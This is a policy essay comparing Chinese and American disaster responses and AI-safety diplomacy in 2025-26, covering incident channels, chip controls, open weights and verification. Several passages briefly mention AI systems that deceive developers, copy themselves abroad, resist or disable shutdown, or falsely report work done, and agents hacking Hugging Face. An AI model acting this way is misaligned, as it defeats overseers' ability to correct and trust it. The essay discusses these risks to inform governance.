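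By 27 December 2019, several Wuhan hospitals had told local health officials about unusual pneumonia cases, and a laboratory in Guangzhou had found a new coronavirus in a patient's sample, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024). Yet Gao Fu, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December. Two days later, Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours that the disease was SARS or something similar, which was the kind of information that had alerted Gao.

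National experts reached Wuhan on 31 December, but local officials still controlled much of what they saw. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Huang cites Chinese press reports that provincial officials deleted two cases that a hospital had entered in the online system on 9 January. Three days later, they ruled that no hospital could report a case without the province's approval. Wuhan announced no new infections for most of the time that the city and the province were holding their annual political meetings. It put the total at 41 on 11 January, but researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January.

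Not all of this was deliberate. Investigators had noticed that most early patients had links to a seafood market, so they counted only people with such a link as suspected cases. That excluded the patients who would have shown that the virus was spreading between people. Yang says in the interview *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024) that some leading experts feared a broader definition would mean too many tests during flu season. He also thinks local officials needed no explicit order to keep bad news quiet at that time of year, because everyone understood what their superiors wanted.

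The central government was also silent for a time. Xi gave unpublished instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission gave provincial officials a grim assessment in a confidential teleconference. The public heard nothing of it for six days, by which time more than 3,000 people had caught the virus, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. China's foreign ministry called allegations of a cover-up groundless, Fox News reports. Earlier warnings had failed to reach the country's leaders, but during those six days the leaders had been warned and did not tell the public.

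Once Xi publicly ordered action on 20 January, the state moved very fast. It closed off Wuhan three days later and sent more than 42,000 medical staff to the city. Huang cites a study estimating that acting two weeks earlier could have cut China's cases by 86%.

The government still responded faster than it had to SARS. In 2003, 87 days passed between the arrival of the ministry's experts in Guangzhou and the Standing Committee's warning. In Wuhan, the equivalent period was 20 days. But COVID-19 spread faster than SARS and left less time to respond, so the improvement was not enough.

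The laws changed more slowly. The legislature banned the eating of wild land animals in February 2020 but did not revise the main law on infectious diseases until April 2025. The revised law protects people who report outbreaks, and a February 2026 measure rewards those who report first. Yang attributes much of the delay to the zero-Covid policy, whose legitimacy depended on celebrating success rather than examining early mistakes. In the meantime, the government spent heavily on laboratories, equipment and hospitals. This spending was useful but did little to correct the incentives that had kept doctors' warnings from reaching Beijing.

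### A train crash and a secret experiment

On 23 July 2011, lightning disabled a high-speed train near Wenzhou. The signalling failed, and a second train ran into the first, killing 40 people. Investigators found serious design flaws in the control equipment, which the railway ministry had accepted even though the makers had never fully tested it. The ministry both ran and regulated the railways, and it was rapidly expanding a prestigious network, so a delay for more testing would have made its own targets harder to meet.

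The central government had an investigation team by the day after the 2011 Wenzhou train crash, and on 10 August the cabinet decided to lower train speeds, according to Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*. The same China Daily report adds that the railway ministry halted railway construction and recalled the flawed equipment. The investigators blamed 54 people. They missed their deadline by more than a month, and even state media criticized the delay, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The cabinet said that the ministry "did not issue information quickly", as quoted in The Financial Express' *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (2011). China now has the world's largest high-speed rail network and has had no accident on that scale since.

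In the gene-editing case, by contrast, there is little sign that officials knew of anything to conceal. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A 2003 health ministry rule already banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but it carried no serious penalty. Provincial investigators said in January 2019 that he had deliberately evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and some had objected, but none of them alerted the public.

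The authorities stopped He Jiankui's work within days of the announcement that gene-edited babies had been born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and a year later the legislature made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The legislature passed that law about two years after the births, much faster than it reformed the infectious disease law. The Party could punish one scientist and ban a practice that hardly anyone defended without examining its own conduct.

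### Safe industries in China and an unsafe one in America

China's airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s, when several crashes each killed more than 100 people. The regulator then adopted rules modelled on American ones, with help from American officials and manufacturers, and enforced them strictly. Chinese airliners record data on every flight, so a dangerous landing shows up in the data even if the pilot does not report it. Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner crashes from August 2010 until March 2022, when a China Eastern jet crashed and killed all 132 people on board. Two years later, investigators had still not published a cause, so a good safety record does not guarantee openness after an accident.

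China has operated commercial reactors since the early 1990s, and its regulator reports no event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events. In March 2011, five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the cabinet suspended approvals for new reactors for more than a year and a half. The government was therefore willing to delay nuclear power for safety, even though it wanted it very much. But China's nuclear safety record depends largely on what operators and the regulator disclose. In 2021 the French partner in the Taishan plant asked the American government for help with a gas build-up in a reactor, and China then acknowledged that some fuel rods had been damaged. It said the plant was safe, and the operator later shut the reactor down for repairs.

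Democracies can also fail to get information about a hazard to the people who need it, as the United States did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it left the software out of pilots' manuals. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. After a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, two days before the United States did.

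Boeing had similar motives to the officials in Wenzhou and Wuhan, since delay was expensive and the people who would have had to report the bad news were the ones it would embarrass. The greatest difference was the scrutiny that followed. A congressional committee obtained Boeing's internal messages and published a long report that blamed both the company and the regulator, and victims' families sued. No comparable body in China could have published the Party leadership's messages from January 2020. The scrutiny of Boeing came too late to save the passengers, but it made the causes much harder to hide from other regulators.

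### How much resembles AI

Officials and companies that have staked their reputations on AI would have some of the same reasons to keep quiet. China's rules already require reports of cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the disease-reporting system built after SARS was also designed to be fast and was slower in practice.

In other ways AI would be harder to monitor than a disease. Hundreds of doctors in Wuhan could see that their patients were ill, and a train crash is obvious. If a model deceives its developer, only a few engineers with access to its records may be able to tell. Chatham House (2026) points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI's capabilities and failures, which is equally a problem for Washington and Beijing. He Jiankui's experiment is the closest parallel, because a small team did something dangerous before there was a public product to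 inspect. The rule he broke had little force, like China's current guidance on loss of control.

Outsiders helped correct the official account of COVID-19 in 2020. Doctors in Hong Kong identified spread between people, and a case in Thailand showed that the virus had left China. Such outside checks would be less reliable for AI, because foreigners can test a Chinese open-weight model but not one that a company keeps for its own use.

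China's greatest strength in these cases was its speed once its leaders had decided to act. That speed would help if many cities were using a faulty AI agent, since Beijing could order them all to switch it off. It would help much less if a system had already copied itself abroad or could resist a shutdown. With a virus, the state could make up for a late start through a harsh and very damaging lockdown, but it may not be able to make up for a late start if it loses control of an AI system.

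Aviation and nuclear power suggest that effective regulation needs licensing before operation, records that do not depend on anyone's honesty, and a regulator with the power to stop work. China could copy much of this for frontier AI, because there are few developers and their computers can log nearly everything a model does. But aviation regulators had decades of crashes to learn from and could borrow tested standards from abroad, while no comparable standards exist yet for intent alignment.

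### How far a few cases can go

Drexel and Withers drew their cases from disasters, and someone who studied China's airlines and nuclear reactors instead would reach a more favourable conclusion. Only the two epidemics clearly show officials withholding a warning from the central government, and they involve the same branch of government and similar diseases. At Wenzhou the main failures were poor testing and slow disclosure, and He Jiankui hid his work from the state. These four cases can't establish that China is more accident-prone than the United States.

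Secrecy also biases the record in China's favour. If one country has 20 serious accidents and hides half of them, it will appear safer than a country that has 15 and reports them all. A fair comparison would need a full list of accidents and near misses in several industries in both countries, including how long it took to act effectively after the first internal warning, but any such list would omit the accidents that officials kept hidden.

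The cases do support a narrower version of the CNAS argument. China's leaders had good reason to want early warning of another SARS and had paid for a system to provide it, but the people in Wuhan who had to use it had stronger reasons not to. The same could happen with AI even if the Party spent generously on alignment. The cases also suggest that China invests in safety most readily after a disaster it cannot deny, and no Chinese AI system is known to have caused one.

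## How China and the United States have acted on AI safety since 2025

Chinese and American leaders have no AI disaster to learn from, so they have to decide in advance how much speed and growth to give up for safety. Since 2025, each government has made that decision while watching the other. How much each has been willing to give up is a fair guide to whether it fears losing control of AI more than falling behind in it.

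### Plans for winning

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. China signed it, but gave up nothing by doing so, because the declaration imposed no duty that would have slowed developers down.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan for AI that aimed to cut regulation and speed up the building of data centres. It also recommended research on controlling AI systems, but did not recommend that companies wait for the results. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That autumn Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, while Washington was rejecting efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according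 to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology.

China's most important decision of that year was to spread AI through its own economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for an initiative called "AI+". More than 70% of the relevant users should have adopted smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative covers public administration, science, industry and consumer goods.

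The Party has given its officials deadlines for adopting AI, though it could have kept people in sensitive jobs if it feared disobedient machines. Its leaders probably expect to be able to manage them. Channel NewsAsia reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. Wide use may eventually give the Party a stronger reason to invest in alignment, since it will have more to lose from unreliable agents. But the targets measure only adoption, so a city whose agent reports repairs that were never made gets as much credit towards the 70% target as one whose agent reports accurately.

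In 2025, then, the fear of falling behind prevailed in Washington, and the wish for growth and influence prevailed in Beijing.

### Chips and the argument against slowing down

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 could help China catch up, so the administration was evidently weighing money and trade diplomacy as well as that risk.

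Supporters of controls say that a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful. The early race model partly supports this, because a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. But it can take fewer when its rival is more hostile, so a chip ban that increases the lead and the hostility in the same proportion doesn't let the leader take any more precautions. Controls can also push the rival to build its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it developed its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

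The lead also features in what Thorbecke calls America's favourite "but-China" argument, that the United States can't slow down because its rival won't. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that America was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. If the lead were 12 months and American developers worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, it would shrink by half a month every month and last two years. If the lead were only eight months, as the American government's test of DeepSeek V4 suggested, it would last 16 months. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up about 3% of a 12-month lead.

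So the argument is good against a long slowdown by one country but poor against short pauses. It also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which the White House has cast doubt on. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI in "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If Chinese developers do rely on copying, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy, and the lead would last longer than calculated.

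The memo came out before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed there on new channels for dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls their promise uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

### Amodei's proposal

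On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

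This was an attempt to escape the race by having everyone slow down together. Its weak point was that China had little reason to join. Amodei has also supported restrictions on chip exports and, according to Mint, measures that would slow Chinese progress enough to widen the American lead. Those positions are consistent with a joint slowdown, since a leader that is further ahead can be more careful, but they mean China would be agreeing to a common pace with companies whose best-known spokesman wanted it to stay behind.

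Chinese state media criticized the three men's remarks within two days. China Daily called the remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the men's plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, Channel NewsAsia reports. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance.

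None of the three replies argued that AI is safe. Global Times wrote that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", and objected to who would write the rules. The editorials are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear, because a state newspaper would probably have attacked a proposal from Amodei whatever officials thought of the danger. But they show that the leadership saw no need to deny the danger when rejecting the plan.

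Trump rejected it for a different reason. Axios reports that by 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he also asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country would keep its dominance over China. Fear of falling behind decided the matter in Washington, and China, which is already behind, had much the same fear when it objected to being held back.

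### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

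*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side the two governments' nearly identical accounts of their agreement on AI. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government wrote that it would take place in November. The White House also used the term "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese government still used "AI" in its own text, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

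Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that the idea came from Bessent, who had suggested it to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed its new name.

The next day Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did not want to share technology either, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A country can warn another about an accident without slowing down or revealing how its models work, which is probably why both governments could accept the agreement.

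Still, Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The same article quotes Guo, two weeks after his remark about fearmongering, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. China's government seems much more willing to discuss loss of control in a forum it helped set up.

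### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be more useful for intent alignment than an alarm line, because a country that found a test misleading could warn the other, which the same test may also mislead.

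Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump had reportedly delayed tougher limits, saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

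The two governments gave rather different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. In China's account, Xi said both countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Thorbecke notes that this was the Chinese readout's only line on the subject.

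The American account came mainly from Trump and Bessent, who claimed more than China's readout did. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. China's readout doesn't mention the military in its line on AI, although "human control" could include military use. If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

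Even so, a rule that a person must approve an attack limits what commanders may delegate. It would not make the system that recommends the attack more honest with that person.

Trump did change his tone, for several possible reasons. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure over increasing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had turned against unlimited building of data centres. He may also have wanted a result to announce from a trip that had produced few others. He still thought of AI as a race. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), and he promised to stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

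It is unclear how much of September's agreement is working. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the dialogue had been launched. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found six days later that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Thorbecke, writing on 1 December, could judge the Shenzhen talks only by the leaders' brief remarks. Officials may have met privately, and they would not necessarily publicise the channel's first use. The public evidence shows that the leaders have discussed AI and that the dialogue exists in name, but not that the channel works.

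By contrast, the chip rule was in force three days after it was announced. The comparison is a little unfair, because one government can impose an export rule by itself, while a channel needs two. But neither government has yet accepted a binding limit on its own frontier models that is meant to prevent loss of control.

### Why China gives its models away

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, with the government's encouragement. Schaefer sees this as a rare opportunity to make the world dependent on Chinese technology while few cheap, open American alternatives exist. Publishing weights also suits companies short of chips, since foreign customers who run a model on their own computers don't use the developer's chips.

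Chinese developers also argue that open models help safety because security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. Channel NewsAsia reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

But open release makes any later limit harder to enforce. If the two countries agreed in 2028 to bar developers from offering models above a certain level of hacking skill, the agreement could stop new models, but people could still use and further train the copies of older ones they had already downloaded. Restrictions on American models would also lose their effect sooner. If Chinese developers follow 8 to 18 months behind and release their models openly, a dangerous ability that OpenAI keeps behind registration today could be free to download within a year and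 a half.

The effect on the risk of losing control depends on how capable the models are. A weak model that disobeys its user does little harm wherever it runs, but if a strong model did so, neither the Chinese nor the US government could order every user to switch it off.

Beijing may be reconsidering what it lets AI companies release abroad. The Commerce Ministry's reported talks with developers in July and the draft export controls of October both suggested limits. Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, could not tell whether the discussion came from real concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology and know-how to foreigners. A third possible motive is fear of hackers, which best fits the draft's focus on malware.

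The details of a final rule should help distinguish these motives. A government worried about losing know-how would restrict exports but not domestic releases. One worried about criminals would restrict models both at home and abroad, based on how well they can hack. One worried about loss of control would check whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its operators, and would also apply the rule to models that companies use only in-house.

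### Partner or opponent

Some people expect China to be a natural partner for limits on AI. Its leaders often say that people must stay in control, and the Party has little to gain from machines that act on their own. The Party can also enforce an agreement on Chinese companies more easily than an American president can on American ones. In 2023, for example, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them.

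Recent policy gives this view some support. Channel NewsAsia reports that China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse says would be the world's first. According to Thorbecke, officials have announced plans for laws covering AI's whole life cycle, which could apply to models before release. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said that no single company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. The commission's main job is to promote growth, so this statement is more surprising than it would be from the CAC.

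Others think that each side talks about safety to gain an advantage. The Chinese editorials took this view of Amodei. Thorbecke writes that some circles in America regard Beijing itself as the AI safety risk. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that as Chinese models catch up with American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns about safety. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent himself has said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use.

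A government can believe a statement that also serves it tactically, so showing that the statement is tactical doesn't settle whether it is sincere. The limits each government would accept are more useful evidence. A ceiling on AI capability would bind American developers first, because they would reach it first, while Chinese developers could keep catching up. China could therefore support a ceiling without fearing AI. A freeze would stop all developers where they are and make the American lead permanent, so the United States could support a freeze without fearing AI. China has not accepted a freeze, and the United States has not accepted a ceiling. Either government would be giving up something it badly wants by doing so, which would make its fear of losing control of AI hard to doubt.

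A Chinese government intent on keeping control might refuse a limit on AI even if the limit would make it safer. The Party may fear a rogue system, but if it believes that permanent inferiority would also threaten its rule, a freeze that keeps China behind would replace one danger with another. An agreement that American companies draft while American officials tighten chip controls looks to Beijing much more like such a freeze than a ceiling that both countries could reach.

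Thorbecke thinks appealing to each side's self-interest is more likely to work than a grand agreement, and suggests that companies and researchers share safety findings without a treaty. That seems right for methods that both countries want and that give neither an advantage, such as a better way to stop agents from disabling their shutdown software.

### What each side could check

A limit on AI does little for a government that can't tell whether its rival is following it. In the race models where rivals can respond to each other, a side also gains less from cheating when the other finds out quickly. Some things are much easier to check than others.

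| What a rival might want to know | How it could find out | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | Sales records and export licences | Smuggled and domestically made chips |
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images and power use | What the computers are doing |
| What a published open-weight model can do | Download and test it | Stronger versions kept in-house |
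| What a closed commercial model can do | Test it as a customer | Abilities behind filters, and unreleased models |
| Whether an agent has broken into foreign systems | Traces on the victim's computers | Attacks that nobody notices or can attribute |
| Whether a model deceives its own developer | Inspectors or whistleblowers inside the company | Almost everything, without such access |

For now, the United States can see more of Chinese models than China can see of American ones, because so many Chinese developers publish their weights. If Beijing restricted open releases, fewer people could misuse the models, but American testers would lose their best view of Chinese progress. Chip controls involve a similar trade-off. Washington can count the chips it licenses, but that count will cover a smaller share of China's supply as China makes more of its own.

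Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would have to show inspectors a training history that matched the records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, checking 300 at random would find at least one chip from that run 95% of the time. This calculation applies only to registered chips. Each government would also have to let inspectors near its most valuable technology, and Trump has said that he is not looking to open anything up.

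China relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Unlike Anthropic, it has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. American companies have begun to admit evaluators, but they are not expected to admit Chinese officials. If the Chinese government distrusts American companies, it may also distrust reports by American evaluators, and the US government would have the same doubts about Chinese evaluators such as Concordia.

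The incident channel is a more realistic place to start. Paul Triolo suggests that an obvious trigger for using it would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The victim would have its own evidence, so neither government would depend entirely on the other's word. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

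Neither country is fully ready for such a channel. American developers' main reporting duties come from states such as California, but the federal government would run the channel. China has a national rule on cybersecurity incidents, but it may not cover every AI failure. The channel would also depend on bad news reaching the capital, and news of the outbreak in Wuhan reached Beijing late even though a reporting system existed.

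The specialists VOA interviewed had low expectations. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

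Intent alignment is probably the hardest thing for either country to verify. Even a developer with full access to a model may be unable to tell whether it is intent-aligned, and a foreign inspector would have less access and less time. A workable agreement would therefore have to set rules for things outsiders can observe, such as the computing power used in training, the tests a company runs before using a model in-house, or the permissions it gives to agents.
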